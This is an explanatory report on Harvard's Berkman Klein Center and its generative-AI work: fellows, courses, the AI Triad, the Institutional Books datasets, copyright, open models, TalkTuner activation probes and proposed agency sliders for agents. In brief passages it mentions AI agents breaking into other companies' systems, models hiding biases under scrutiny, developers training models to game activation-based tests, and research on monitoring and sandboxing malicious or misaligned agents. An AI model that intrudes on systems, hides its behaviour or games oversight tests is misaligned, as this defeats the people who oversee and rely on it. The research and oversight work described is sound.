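# The Berkman Klein Center's work on generative AI since 2023

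## What the center is and how it turned to generative AI

The Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society is a research center at Harvard University, with offices at Harvard Law School, that studies how digital technology affects people, law and public life. It began in 1996, when studying the internet's effects on society was "both novel and niche", as law professor and co-founder Jonathan Zittrain recalls in the center's *2024-2025 Update*. The center became known for its work on internet law and copyright, and for projects it built or helped start. Creative Commons, the organization behind more than 2.5 billion licenses that let people share creative work freely, developed there. So did Lumen, a database of legal demands to remove online material, which dates from 2002 and is the center's longest-running current project. The center also had a part in founding ICANN, the nonprofit that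 manages the internet's core infrastructure.

Since 2023 a growing share of the center's work has been about generative AI, systems that produce text, images, sound or code on request. Chatbots such as ChatGPT use a large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict, and so produce, language. Most LLMs are also foundation models, which a developer trains on broad data and other people adapt for many uses. An AI agent is a system that acts with limited human involvement to pursue a goal someone has given it, for example by buying something or writing and running code.

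### Who speaks for the center

The center has an executive director and a staff, whose announcements and projects come closest to representing the center as a whole. They work under a board of fifteen faculty directors from law, computer science, business and other fields, chaired by Zittrain. The directors also publish and talk to the press in their own names, as professors. Fellows come for a fixed term to pursue their own projects. Affiliates and faculty associates also work independently but have looser ties to the center. Invited speakers represent themselves or their employers.

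The distinction between members' views and the center's own is an old one. Some members once fought the retroactive extension of US copyright up to the Supreme Court, while colleagues argued the other side. The distinction is easy to miss on the center's website, which publishes all their views together. In June 2023 the Berkman Klein Center (2023) relayed comments from a law school magazine by two of its directors, the law professors Rebecca Tushnet and Zittrain, including the remark that no existing practice or social contract covered what LLMs were doing. In January 2024 the Berkman Klein Center (2024) pointed readers to a magazine article by Ethan Zuckerman, a faculty associate, on the power struggle between AI "doomers" and "accelerationists". Both pieces give the opinions of the individuals and do not commit the center to a position.

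### From scattered talks to a research program

The Berkman Klein Center first responded to generative AI by holding conversations about it. Its *Ethics and Governance of AI* page lists an April 2023 discussion of copyright and AI training with the University of Ottawa, and three online conversations in May 2023 on "accountable technical oversight" of generative AI, with guests such as the security researcher Bruce Schneier and the journalist Julia Angwin. In spring 2024, several talks came out of the Institute for Rebooting Social Media, a temporary program at the center, and treated AI much like a platform. Robert Gorwa and Michael Veale discussed how the marketplaces where people share models should moderate them. Dave Willner spoke on how foundation models might help or harm content moderation. The talks were a natural start for a center that knew platforms well, but they did not form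 a research program.

The same list roughly shows what changed afterwards. It has ten AI events for all of 2024, only one of them after May, and eighteen for January to April 2026 alone (perhaps seventeen, since one workshop seems to appear twice). The list is a selection, so better record-keeping may explain part of the rise, though probably not most of it.

The center helped incubate the Institutional Data Initiative, a Harvard Law School Library effort to supply public-domain material for AI training. In 2025 the center closed the Institute for Rebooting Social Media, a three-year "pop-up" launched in 2021 that had brought together nearly 40 scholars and practitioners. The center describes the institute as the precursor of its Applied Social Media Lab, which builds software for better online discussion, though the lab started in 2023 and the two ran side by side until the institute closed.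 The center thus continued its work on social media, mainly as engineering, while AI became central to its plans.

New leadership arrived at about the same time. Alex Pascal, whose background is in technology governance, domestic policy and national security, became executive director in mid-2025. In *A Letter from Executive Director Alex Pascal*, he describes the center's purpose as making sense of the digital environment and ensuring that it promotes "human agency, dignity, and genuine connection", a phrase that recurs in nearly all of the center's announcements since. By the end of July, Josh Joseph had joined as the center's first Chief AI Scientist. Joseph holds an MIT doctorate on how artificial systems learn to operate in complex environments, has developed AI for finance and the life sciences, and had already taught at Harvard Law School with Zittrain. The center presented his appointment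 as a deeper commitment to in-house AI research, and assigned him to build the infrastructure for it and lead work on measuring and guiding the agency of AI systems.

That is a real change of role, because a center that convenes people can cover any topic with a room and a moderator, while experiments need staff, computing and a settled question. Better tools may have made experiments easier to run. Joseph (2026) said in a January interview that coding agents such as Claude Code were already better at writing software and running experiments than most junior engineers and researchers he had worked with, though they still needed a good deal of oversight.

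The fellowships also shifted toward AI. Fellows normally start in the fall, but in 2026 the center added a spring group of fourteen, with terms from March 9 to August 31, and explicitly tied it to its AI research agenda. In *BKC Announces New Fellows for Spring 2026*, Rebecca Tabasky, the center's director of community, attributed the early start to the urgency of the moment. Much of this group worked on governing or controlling AI. Stephen Casper, a researcher on AI safeguards, came to study the technical problems that new AI governance institutions face. Kerrick Staley came to study how people can monitor and control advanced agents, even when the agents behave maliciously.

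By a rough count, more than half of the fifteen new fellows for 2026–27 study what AI does to people's relationships, beliefs, agency or sense of self, compared with about a third of the spring group. In the Berkman Klein Center's *BKC Welcomes 2026-27 Fellows*, Pascal describes an "emerging focus on AI and the human experience". Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, compares AI-generated empathy with human empathy, using behavioral experiments, eye-tracking and brain recordings. Sabriya Alam studies the religious guidance that Muslims in the United States get through AI. The youth safety initiative that the center launched in July 2026 is also part of this shift toward AI's effects on people. The new group still includes work on technical safety. Sam Suri plans to work with James Mickens, a computer scientist on the board, on sandboxing misaligned models, which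 means running them in a closed-off environment where they can do little damage. The descriptions of the fellows' work date from the start of their terms, so they describe plans rather than results.

### Teaching

The center teaches both educators and working professionals about AI. In February 2024 it held an AI Pedagogy Workshop for educators who felt challenged, inspired or overwhelmed by the technology. That spring metaLAB, an arts and education group with ties to the center, held its own AI events, including a talk by Petra Molnar on surveillance at borders. The center and Harvard Law School also created an executive course for working professionals, *AI and the Law: Navigating the New Legal Landscape*, led by the law professor Terry Fisher. The course was the center's first in executive education, and combined a grounding in the technology with the legal questions it raises.

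The subject was changing quickly when Zittrain, Joseph and Jordi Weinstock taught "Agentic AI and the Law" in spring 2025. On the first day they had Operator, an OpenAI agent that could use websites, order cookies for the class. Joseph had to step in a few times, including when the agent tried to have the cookies delivered to Portugal. Less than a year later he found the demonstration "a bit boring" and was thinking of having an agent sit the law school admission test instead. By November 2026, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Events* listing, the staff of another course, "Agentic Legal Engineering", were holding a "botluck" to introduce people to running swarms of agents.

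### The AI Triad

The center describes itself as a "big tent" with no political or ideological tests. People disagree about both what AI is and what to do about it, and the center sorts their views into three groups that it calls the AI Triad. According to the center's *AI Triad* event page, accelerationists see AI as a force for progress and economic growth. "Safetyists", the center's word for safety advocates, warn that rapid development could create existential risks faster than people can learn to control them. Skeptics distrust stories of both salvation and doom, and focus instead on how AI deepens existing social and economic inequalities.

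Zuckerman's 2024 article was about two camps, accelerationists and safetyists, who both assume that AI will transform the world. Adding the third camp, skeptics, changes the argument because they doubt that assumption. The first two can debate each other without having to defend it.

The center based a panel on this scheme in November 2025. Zittrain moderated, and the speakers were Jason Crawford of the Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes technological progress; Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which concentrates on AI and corporate power; and Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group on AI's national security risks. In early 2026 the center ran a law school course, *Debates On Frontier Artificial Intelligence Governance*, in which students met guests from each camp, read the relevant law and learned to map the assumptions behind each position. The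 five public talks listed with the course seem less evenly spread across the camps, though their titles are weak evidence. One was on tort law as a check on catastrophic AI risk, another was on lawsuits for "safe AI", and none had an obviously skeptical title. The center had also hosted a skeptic in April 2025, when Arvind Narayanan presented the case for AI as "normal technology".

Jeffrey Snover joined the center as a fellow in spring 2026 to turn the Triad into a tool, the "AI Triad Rosetta Stone". He is an engineer who invented the PowerShell scripting language and retired from senior posts at Microsoft and Google. Snover argues that the policy debate fails because the three camps use the same words for different things. A safetyist may use "harm" to mean an irreversible catastrophe, while a skeptic may mean a biased system or a lost job. He proposes tracing each dispute to one of three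 sources: different goals, disagreement about the facts, or different methods of analyzing the same facts. He planned to survey existing frameworks, combine them into one, test it in workshops with people from opposing camps, and publish a toolkit in 2026 for policymakers, journalists and engineers. The plan also included optional software that would color a document to show where the camps agree.

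The sorting would help a legislator, who can commission a study to settle a question of fact but has to bargain over a question of goals. But as a teacher commented under Snover's post, politicians and oligarchs care about votes and money, and may not want the conversation at all. Snover's scheme includes a category for incentives, so it could label such a case correctly, but the label wouldn't give anyone a reason to negotiate.

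Zittrain took the same question to a wider audience in October 2026 with a podcast. It is about why leading thinkers who look at the same technology "envision profoundly different futures", according to Harvard Law School's *Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society* page.

### A panel in practice

One such exchange was a panel on September 14, 2026, which opened a separate year-long series that the center runs with Harvard's Public Culture Project on how AI changes the ways people make meaning. The Berkman Klein Center's *Is AI "All Too Human"?* (2026) announced the series that month. The panel, the Berkman Klein Center's *What Rough Beast...?*, paired Ken Archer, a product leader in responsible AI at Microsoft, with Jackson Kernion, who leads the human feedback program at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Moira Weigel, a literary scholar and faculty associate, moderated,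 and more than 100 people came. Two days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged AI companies to slow down so that safety work could catch up.

According to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic and Microsoft Researchers Weigh Limits of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Archer put the probability of artificial general intelligence at zero, though he said he was "super excited" about AI in general. He argued that people who forecast machine superintelligence misjudge how science progresses, much as some physicists in the 1700s did when they thought their field was nearly finished. That history is a reason to distrust confident forecasts, including Archer's forecast of zero, since those physicists underestimated what was still to come. Kernion said language models differ from people in experience rather than ability, because they lack the "continuity of experience" that a person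 brings to each encounter.

Kernion worried more about misuse than about runaway capability, and wanted developers to use a slowdown to work on guardrails and better measure the reward signals they use in training. He called recent cases of AI agents breaking into other companies' systems "clear failures of alignment", and said that such behavior is not hard to catch but that nobody had been monitoring in the well-known cases. Archer objected to how people in the labs talk about models. He said they call models friends and blur the fact that models do not reason about ethics as humans do, which "justifiably" frightens the public.

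Neither man fits into just one of the Triad's three camps. Archer doubts the grand forecasts, as skeptics do, but he is an enthusiast who works for a large AI company. Kernion's employer is known for its warnings about catastrophic risk, and his own first worry was misuse. In the Crimson's account, neither said much about bias, jobs or inequality, the skeptics' main concerns, which is perhaps unsurprising since both guests work in the industry. Snover's three sources of conflict describe their disagreements better than the three camps do. They disagreed over facts and method when discussing general intelligence, and mostly over values when discussing whether to call a model a friend.

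Anthropic trains Claude on a constitution, a document that sets out the values the model should follow. In the panel's most informative moment, Kernion, an Anthropic employee, publicly admitted in answer to a question that the constitution "is not representative of the world" and reflected "a certain mindset from San Francisco". A week later, *One effort to safeguard humanity* (Larkin, 2026) discussed AI constitutions on Harvard's official news site, and on November 3 the center held an evening event on what law can teach developers about writing and interpreting them.

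Apart from its events, the Triad's most visible product is its vocabulary. Tech Policy Press' *The Age of AI Anxiety and the Hope of Democratic Resistance* divides the expert debate into the same three camps and credits Zittrain with the framing. Rumman Chowdhury, who studies AI accountability, also ran a student seminar at the center on the concept of intelligence and released recordings of the unscripted sessions as a six-episode podcast.

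There is much less evidence that any of this changes minds, and the best of it concerns one person. A comment under Snover's post, apparently by Snover himself, says that his strong opinions had weakened on every topic he had tested and that he had changed his mind on several. The "All Too Human" series should leave a fuller record, since the center is collecting attendees' input at each event and plans to have a "digital artifact" of the community's thinking by the end of spring 2027. To learn whether a panel changed anyone's mind, the center would have to ask the same people before and after.

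## Openness: training data, copyright and open models

In AI, "open" can describe data, models or computing power. Open data is material that anyone may use to train a model. An open model has trained parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. Public computing power is hardware that a government or university shares with people who can't afford their own, as the US National Science Foundation began doing with a pilot program in 2024. A developer can offer one without the others, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did in January 2025 when it released the parameters of its R1 model but not its training data. People around the center have argued about models and hardware, but their most concrete work has been on data.

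### A library's books as training data

The Institutional Data Initiative, a Harvard Law School Library effort that the center helped incubate, works with libraries and similar institutions to publish their collections as data for AI. The library deserves more of the credit than the center. According to the Library Innovation Lab, a group within the library, Greg Leppert developed the initiative there before it became a separate project. The center and the library also had people in common. Leppert, the initiative's executive director, was also the center's chief technologist, according to Harvard Law School's *Food for AI thought and the library initiative improving AI's digital diet*. Zittrain was faculty director of the lab when he and Leppert publicly launched the initiative in December 2024.

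Its first release, in June 2025, was the text of 983,004 Harvard Library volumes. Google had been scanning the library's books since 2006, and the team retrieved the files from Google. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) reports a total of 242 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. English makes up about 44 percent of the text in the full scanned collection, German 17 percent and French 14 percent. Software detected 379 languages, many only in passages. About two-thirds of the books have a usable date in the catalog, and nearly nine in ten of those appeared between 1820 and 1920. Literature is the largest subject, followed by law.

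The team relied on copyright judgments from HathiTrust, a digital library that preserves copies of the same scans, instead of making its own. It matched each book's barcode to HathiTrust's rights database and released only the volumes listed there as free of copyright, at least in the United States. That excluded 16,902 volumes known to be under copyright and 75,353 whose status was unknown. HathiTrust sometimes makes mistakes, and some of the books may still be under copyright in other countries, so the initiative leaves users to make their own legal assessment.

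The text needed cleaning because scanning software copies a page's layout along with its words. It breaks sentences at the end of each line, keeps hyphens and puts page numbers in the middle of paragraphs. Cargnelutti and colleagues used Phi-4, a Microsoft language model, to label about 235,000 sample lines by type, such as heading, page number or piece of a paragraph. They trained a much smaller model on those labels and combined its predictions with simple rules to put the paragraphs back together. The small model matched Phi-4's labels only 71 percent of the time, and it found just 7 million page numbers in about 335 million pages, so many page numbers must remain in the text. But the job took only about five days on one Apple computer chip, and the team published the original text alongside the cleaned version. The team cleaned only books in the five most common languages, which left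 books in rarer languages, where good training text is scarcest, uncleaned.

The release was only partly open. Anyone could use the catalog data, but people who wanted the text had to give contact details and accept the Institutional Data Initiative's *Terms of Use for Early-Access*. Those terms prohibit commercial use and redistribution of the books, and require anyone affiliated with a company to contact the initiative first. In Open Future's *Common Pile and Institutional Books datasets chart two pathways for AI Commons* (2025), Alek Tarkowski compared the release with the Common Pile, a collection that the research group EleutherAI released the same month without such restrictions. Tarkowski called Harvard's terms "severe limitations" by the usual standards of open data, but defended them. He argued that without limits the largest labs would simply take the books, while restricting access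 lets the library negotiate for something in return.

A user on Hugging Face, the site that hosts the books, predicted the opposite, that companies would ignore the restriction and it would hurt only researchers who wanted to share their work freely. The Institutional Data Initiative replied that the final version would carry a permissive license. Meanwhile, at least one research project has been restricted in the way the user feared. The Corpus of Open Greek, which scholars compiled to train a model that restores damaged ancient texts, takes nearly nine-tenths of its 590 million words from the Harvard books. The rest comes from open-access and public-domain sources, yet the whole corpus carries the initiative's early-access terms.

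### New releases in 2026

Early users of Harvard's books ran into a different problem. Most developers clean training data with tools designed for web pages, which often discard every language but English and delete any passage that appears twice. Discarding the other languages would alone remove half of Harvard's collection. *Institutional Books — Enriched Text* (Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues, August 2026) describes a 217-billion-token version that labels such material and lets users decide what to drop. It marks the language of each paragraph, flags duplicates, and separates the main text from material such as title pages and indexes. Historians can also use the labels to trace a quotation from book to book, because the repeated passages are still there.

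In *Institutional Books — Visual Elements*, a second team (Mendez, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2026) extracted 22.6 million illustrations, photographs, charts and pieces of printed music from the same volumes. They used an OpenAI model to write experimental captions, and OpenAI covered the cost of about $4,400 with credits. Vision models trained on web data learn mostly from recent images, and the team hopes that these older ones will fill the gap. However, the pictures come disproportionately from English-language books and from illustrated subjects such as science and art.

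The initiative also went beyond Harvard's own collections, working with the Boston Public Library to process 1,473,635 newspaper pages from 1795 to 1930. English (2026) announced the release in September in *Historical newspapers dataset released*. Ordinary scanning software garbles newspapers because it reads straight across the columns. In *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2026) describe training a small model to draw a box around each article or advertisement, then having other software read each box separately. The resulting dataset contains 83.1 million items and 16.3 billion tokens. They estimate that producing that much text with a leading commercial model would have cost $250,000 to $800,000.

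They ran both a traditional text-recognition program and an AI model on every item. The traditional program garbles damaged print, while the AI model can fill in missing letters from context, which restores some words and invents others. Historians can compare the two outputs, which matters because an invented name looks as clean as a real one. The Boston Public Library says that once it has added the new data to its online collections, people will be able to search for a single death notice without paging through whole issues.

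### Does it level the playing field?

In *Possibilities & Perils in the Digital Space*, the Berkman Klein Center said it hoped the initiative would "level the playing field" by giving individual researchers and smaller AI companies material that normally takes great resources to assemble. An Associated Press story excerpted in infoDOCKET's *AI chatbots need more books to learn from* (2025) called the books "just a drop" of what the most advanced systems take in. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens in 2024, over sixty times as many as Harvard released.

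The books are also old. To measure the effect of age, Lowry-Duda and colleagues used a small modern language model to score how predictable each paragraph was, in bits per byte, where a lower number means more predictable. The typical book scored about 2.5 in the 17th century, 1.4 in the mid-19th and 1.0 by the mid-20th. Some of that decline reflects cleaner scans of newer books, but much of the rest is probably because older prose differs more from today's. No public-domain collection of this kind will teach a model about modern medicine or software.

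The best-documented uses so far take advantage of the Harvard books' age. TypewriterLM, a model trained only on English text from before 1913, gets 97.7 percent of its training text from them. Another "vintage" model, talkie, was trained on text published before 1931, including these books. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes the aim as learning about AI in general by studying a model with no knowledge of the modern world. One test measures how surprising later news events are to the model. K2-V2, an open reasoning model, uses the books more conventionally, as a source of long documents. These are good results for research, but none shows a small company catching up with a large one.

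Large companies can use the books as well. Google scanned them, so the release mostly gives Google's rivals something Google already had. Microsoft and OpenAI supported the initiative from the start with unrestricted gifts, and by August 2026 Meta and the trading firm Jane Street had joined them. A radio report carried by Connecticut Public (2025) described the arrangement as an exchange in which AI companies help pay for the work and get to train on good material that is unlikely to bring lawsuits. Leppert said in the same report that the goal was not to give those companies "advantaged access", and that improvements to the data also go back to the libraries.

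Nothing in the published papers contradicts Leppert. But the early-access terms are awkward, because every company must ask permission from an organization that some of the largest companies fund. A startup without lawyers may never ask. The initiative could settle the doubt by publishing a list of the companies that have requested access and what each received.

### Copyright in training and in outputs

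Public-domain books appeal to developers partly because using them avoids copyright disputes. Training a model involves copying the works in its training data. In the United States, developers who copy protected works without permission usually rely on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying depending on its purpose and its effect on the market for the original.

Federal trial judges reached different answers in 2025 on whether copying protected works to train AI is fair use. In February, Stephanos Bibas rejected a fair use defense by Ross Intelligence, which had copied a competitor's legal summaries to build a search tool, though not a generative one. In June, William Alsup found that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not, and Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. That same week, Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta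 because the authors suing it had offered too little evidence of harm to their sales. He added that in many cases a flood of competing AI-written books could defeat a fair use defense. The judges disagreed about whether new works that compete with the originals without copying them count as harm, and their rulings do not bind other judges.

In April 2023, before any of these rulings, the center held a discussion with the University of Ottawa about text and data mining, in which software analyzes a large body of writing for patterns. Ruth Okediji, a law professor and one of the center's directors, spoke with Michael Geist and Faith Majekolagbe. Researchers used text and data mining long before chatbots, and a rule that blocks AI companies from copying books could also block researchers.

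Another director, Terry Fisher, has long worked on how to pay creators. His 2004 book *Promises to Keep* proposed that the government tax internet access and devices, track how often people play each song or film, and divide the money accordingly, so that the public could share the works freely. A similar fund could pay authors whose books are used to train AI, but it would be much harder to divide because a model's answer does not usually show which of its millions of sources contributed to it.

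Developers might avoid the problem by training only on material that is free to use. EleutherAI tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter model on the Common Pile, and Tarkowski reports that it matched or beat similar models on standard tests. Those were small models, so the result does not show what a leading lab would lose by giving up protected works. Sorting the material is also difficult, because people sometimes post protected works under an open license they had no right to grant.

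Copyright also raises the question of who owns what a model produces. US law protects only works with a human author, and in January 2025 the US Copyright Office concluded that writing a prompt does not generally give a person enough control over the result to count as its author. Someone who edits the output or arranges it creatively can own that contribution. Authorship is hard to judge when a person has rewritten a prompt fifty times. In June 2026 the Berkman Klein Center highlighted a Harvard Law Today article on this difficulty that described copyright law as "struggling" to keep up.

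The copyright rules for training and for output affect each other. A studio that can't copyright AI-generated pictures has a reason to keep hiring illustrators, however the courts rule on training.

### Open models and the hardware behind them

Zittrain has favored openness on the internet for decades. In his letter introducing the center's 2024-2025 review, he praises a network that let anyone build on it "without the barriers of government licensing" or a company's approval. The argument is that no gatekeeper can predict which inventions will matter, so it is better to let people try things and deal with harms as they appear.

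He finds the case less clear for AI. Open models let researchers inspect a system directly and let small companies adapt one without paying a large lab. They also let anyone remove the safeguards, and a developer that discovers a dangerous ability after release cannot recall the copies. This makes it harder to rely on the internet's usual approach of fixing problems after they appear.

Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who co-founded Creative Commons, draws a firmer conclusion and favors regulating computing power. The rationale is that chips are much harder to copy than model files. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialized chips, which only a few companies make and which sit in large data centers. A government can therefore find and count them, and set conditions before a dangerous model exists. In August 2024, Lessig joined three prominent AI researchers in supporting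 SB 1047, a California bill that partly took this approach. It would have applied to models above a threshold of training computation and cost, and required data center operators to check customers who bought enough computing power to train such a model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that smaller models could be just as dangerous.

Zittrain doubts that controlling hardware would work, with good reason. Developers keep finding ways to do more with fewer chips, so a fixed threshold covers less each year. Running or modifying a finished model also takes far less hardware than training it, so controls on training do little once someone has released the parameters. Lessig's position is still defensible, because a rule that delays the most capable models by a year or two could give others time to prepare. But the rule would have to keep changing and would need cooperation from other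 countries.

DeepSeek intensified the disagreement. It built R1 despite US limits on selling advanced chips to China, and then let anyone download it. In March 2025, Ben Brooks, a fellow who had earlier run public policy at the open image model developer Stability AI, gave a talk at the center on regulation after DeepSeek. Its title, "Open Source Lawfare", presents law as a weapon in the fight over open models. DeepSeek strengthens the case against strict American rules on releasing models. If US companies stop publishing theirs, developers around the world can build on Chinese ones, and the United States loses influence without making the technology any less available.

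That reasoning works best for models no more capable than those already in circulation. If an American lab is well ahead, publishing its model could give everyone a new ability months or years before a foreign rival would have. A regulator could therefore leave most open models alone and ask for testing only before the release of one that is clearly more capable than those people can already download.

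## Agency: how AI systems see users, act for them and might be limited

A chatbot's answers depend partly on what the model has inferred about the user. In 2023 the computer scientist Fernanda Viégas asked ChatGPT in Portuguese what to wear to a fancy work event. It addressed her as a man and recommended a suit. When she suggested a dress, it agreed and switched to feminine forms. *Inside the Black Box* (Weaver, 2025) reports that Viégas and her longtime collaborator Martin Wattenberg then wondered what else a chatbot might be inferring about its users.

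To find out, they and their colleagues at Harvard's Insight and Interaction Lab, part of the engineering school, built TalkTuner, a dashboard that displays a chatbot's guesses about its user and lets the user change them. Most of the credit belongs to the lab. The Berkman Klein Center's *Inside the Black Box* project page says center researchers helped develop the dashboard, but a notice the center published under the same title (Berkman Klein Center, 2026) credits only the lab. The paper lists only Harvard University and Google Research.

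### How TalkTuner works

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) used LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chat model that Meta released in 2023. They needed an open model because their method requires access to the model's activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They analyzed these activations with linear probes, simple classifiers that each detect one property.

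To train the probes, the team needed conversations with people whose traits it knew. No suitable collection existed, so it used GPT-3.5 and the Llama model to generate 13,900 conversations with simulated users of a specified age group, gender, education level or socioeconomic status. GPT-4 then classified the traits from the text. Its answers matched the labels 88 percent of the time for age, 93 percent for gender and 95 percent for socioeconomic status, but it could not reliably classify education. The team dropped a non-binary category because the generated conversations confused gender identity with sexual orientation.

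At the end of each conversation, the team added an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the activations at its last word, which are 5,120 numbers for each layer. A probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability, for example that the user is over 64. On generated conversations held out of training, the best probes were right 98 percent of the time for age, 97 percent for status, 96 percent for education and 94 percent for gender.

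A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the team also tested how changing that information affects the model's answers. It trained a second set of probes on the activations at the end of the user's latest message. The weights of each probe define a direction, for example toward higher status, and adding a multiple of that direction to the activations shifts the model's representation of the user the same way. The team did this in ten of the model's layers while the model generated its answers. For each trait, the team asked the model 30 questions under two opposite settings, such as female and male. GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to their settings 93 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the trait.

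Some of the changes affected the content of answers as well as their tone. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights, but it said no direct flights existed when the user's status was set to low.

The team then had 19 people use the dashboard to choose an outfit, plan a trip and design an exercise program. After six turns of conversation, its guesses about age, gender and education were right 78 percent of the time on average, well below its accuracy on generated conversations. This is probably because real people are less typical of their demographic groups than the users a model simulates. Across all turns, the guesses were more accurate for men (70 percent) than for women (59 percent).

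Nearly half of the 19 participants found biased answers. One who asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives got only eight days after setting his status to low. Three found that the chatbot gave more detailed answers when they set the gender to male. Another participant, a woman, also got better answers that way and was sad that "the settings to get a better answer didn't actually match my profile". Participants still strongly wanted to see the chatbot's guesses about them, with an average rating of 6.1 out of 7. But 16 of them were students or researchers, and most came from science or technology. The numbers are also dated, since the team tested only Llama 2, which is far weaker than current models.

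### What a visible guess can do

Viégas and Wattenberg gave a talk at the center in March 2025, *How Do AI Chatbots See Us* (Berkman Klein Center, 2025). A month later, in *Dashboards for AI* (2025), they argued that AI systems should have visual instruments, as most other complicated devices do. They also showed the prototype to researchers, technologists and practitioners at "Behind the Black Box", a workshop the center held that year.

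Weaver's account, which the center published that December, reports several worries from the workshop. Some participants thought that probes may reflect stereotypes more than insight, or that a simple display may hide how complex the system is. Others feared that models would start hiding their biases under scrutiny, or that malicious people would turn dashboards into weapons. (The account also lists race among the traits on the dashboard, but the paper did not measure it.)

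The worry about stereotypes is fair, because the probes were trained on conversations in which a language model imitated, say, a woman or a poor person. But a stereotyped reading can still explain an answer. One man in the study kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the model had wrongly classified him as female.

The danger is greater when someone else treats the reading as a fact about the person. Zittrain has described a car dealer's chatbot that uses a friendly conversation to work out how much a buyer is ready to spend. A probe would turn that vague impression into a number that the dealer could store or sell. The workshop proposed giving people access to the traits that models infer about them. This would help them notice mistakes, but stopping the dealer would take a separate rule on what companies may keep. One participant in the study noted that correcting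 the display can also be unpleasant, since a poor user might have to mark their own status as "low".

The workshop's other proposals were to study real conversations as well as generated ones, and to give companies incentives to open their models.

### A slider for agency

Boddy and Joseph (2025), two researchers at the center, want to apply the same method to what an AI agent does. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* treats agency as a property that regulators could measure and limit separately from intelligence, and divides it into three dimensions. Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences and habits across tasks, whatever each task requires. Independent operation is how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions without asking a person. Goal persistence is how steadily it pursues a goal despite obstacles, changing its strategy as needed. An AI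 travel agent might always choose the cheapest flight (preference rigidity), guess the dates rather than ask (independent operation), and try a second website when the first rejects the payment (goal persistence).

Each dimension would get a slider that runs from −1 to 1. The system would apply the setting by changing the activations as the model runs:

h ← h + αv

Here h is the list of activations at a chosen layer, and the arrow means the new list replaces the old one. The direction v comes from a control probe for one dimension, as in TalkTuner. The number α sets how far to push, and a negative α pushes the other way. A second probe measures the current level, and a controller adjusts α until the reading matches the slider. The number α is scaled so that a value of 1 shifts the reading by one standard deviation, a measure of how much readings vary across a set of test scenarios.

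To take an example with invented numbers, suppose a layer has three activations instead of thousands, h = (2.0, −1.0, 0.5), and the reading for persistence is the first plus the second minus the third, or 0.5. The operator sets the slider to −1, so the reading has to fall by 1.5. If v = (0.4, 0.2, −0.4), adding v once raises the reading by 1, so the controller sets α to −1.5. The new activations are (1.4, −1.3, 1.1), which give a reading of −1. If the method works, the agent should now give up sooner, perhaps reporting the rejected payment instead of trying another website.

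Boddy and Joseph propose the method but report no experiment, so it is not yet known whether it works. TalkTuner is encouraging but indirect evidence, because a model can infer someone's age from a few sentences, while persistence may only show over hundreds of steps.

Boddy and Joseph suggest four ways to regulate with such a measure:

- Regulators could require tests before release, like crash tests for cars, to check that an agent stays within its limits when someone tries to push it past them.
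- They could set different limits for different uses. An agent in critical infrastructure might have low rigidity and independence but high persistence, for reliability.
- Insurers could charge more for agents with high agency in sensitive settings, much as car insurers once pushed for airbags.
- Governments could set a hard ceiling that no developer may exceed, to prevent harm on the scale of a whole society.

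Insurers could probably start with a crude measure, because they can correct their prices as claims come in. A hard ceiling needs a much better measure, since it could ban a product based on a measurement.

### Would the measure hold up?

The idea that agency differs from capability has some merit, since a brilliant system can stop to ask before every step and a simple program can pursue a foolish goal forever. Boddy and Joseph are right that most tests of agents mix the two by counting completed tasks. But their own definitions still involve skill, because persisting after a failure means thinking of another approach. An agent that loses track of a long task may lack either persistence or ability. A useful experiment would turn down an agent's persistence and give it short tasks with no obstacles. If it did worse, the setting would be reducing its ability as well.

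The scale is also less uniform than Boddy and Joseph expect, because a slider setting may not mean the same thing in every model. A standard deviation describes the spread of one model's readings, so one unit could be a small change in a model that nearly always gives up and a large one in a model that varies a lot. A legal limit would need to be tied to behavior, such as how often an agent retries after someone tells it no.

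Boddy and Joseph do not claim that their three dimensions are enough, and they omit what the agent can access. Access matters because a less persistent agent with a bank password may do more damage than a more persistent one with no tools. In *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024), a podcast interview, Zittrain described agents with three "dials": how far a system works out its own steps toward a general goal, whether it can act outside the chat window, and whether it keeps running after the person who started it has moved on. The last two depend mostly on permissions and hosting, which a probe can't measure.

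Regulators would also need access to the activations. Anyone can read them in an open model, but users can also remove the slider. In a closed model, the developer controls the slider and access to the activations, so a regulator would have to trust the developer's readings or have the legal power to send testers. Boddy and Joseph argue that activations are harder to fake than outputs. That seems plausible if nobody has trained the model to pass the test, but a developer facing a legal limit would have a reason to train its model to produce low readings.

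Joseph said in January 2026 that the center had a project on measuring agency and controlling it more finely, building on earlier work by members of its community. He also described a project on whether a model is loyal to its user.

### Whose side is the agent on?

The loyalty project aims to detect when a model stops following the user's instruction and follows one that its provider trained into it. Such a detector would be useful, but the behavior it finds wouldn't always be harmful. A provider may train a model to favor the provider's own products, but also to refuse to help build a bomb. The detector would have to distinguish commercial rules from those meant for safety.

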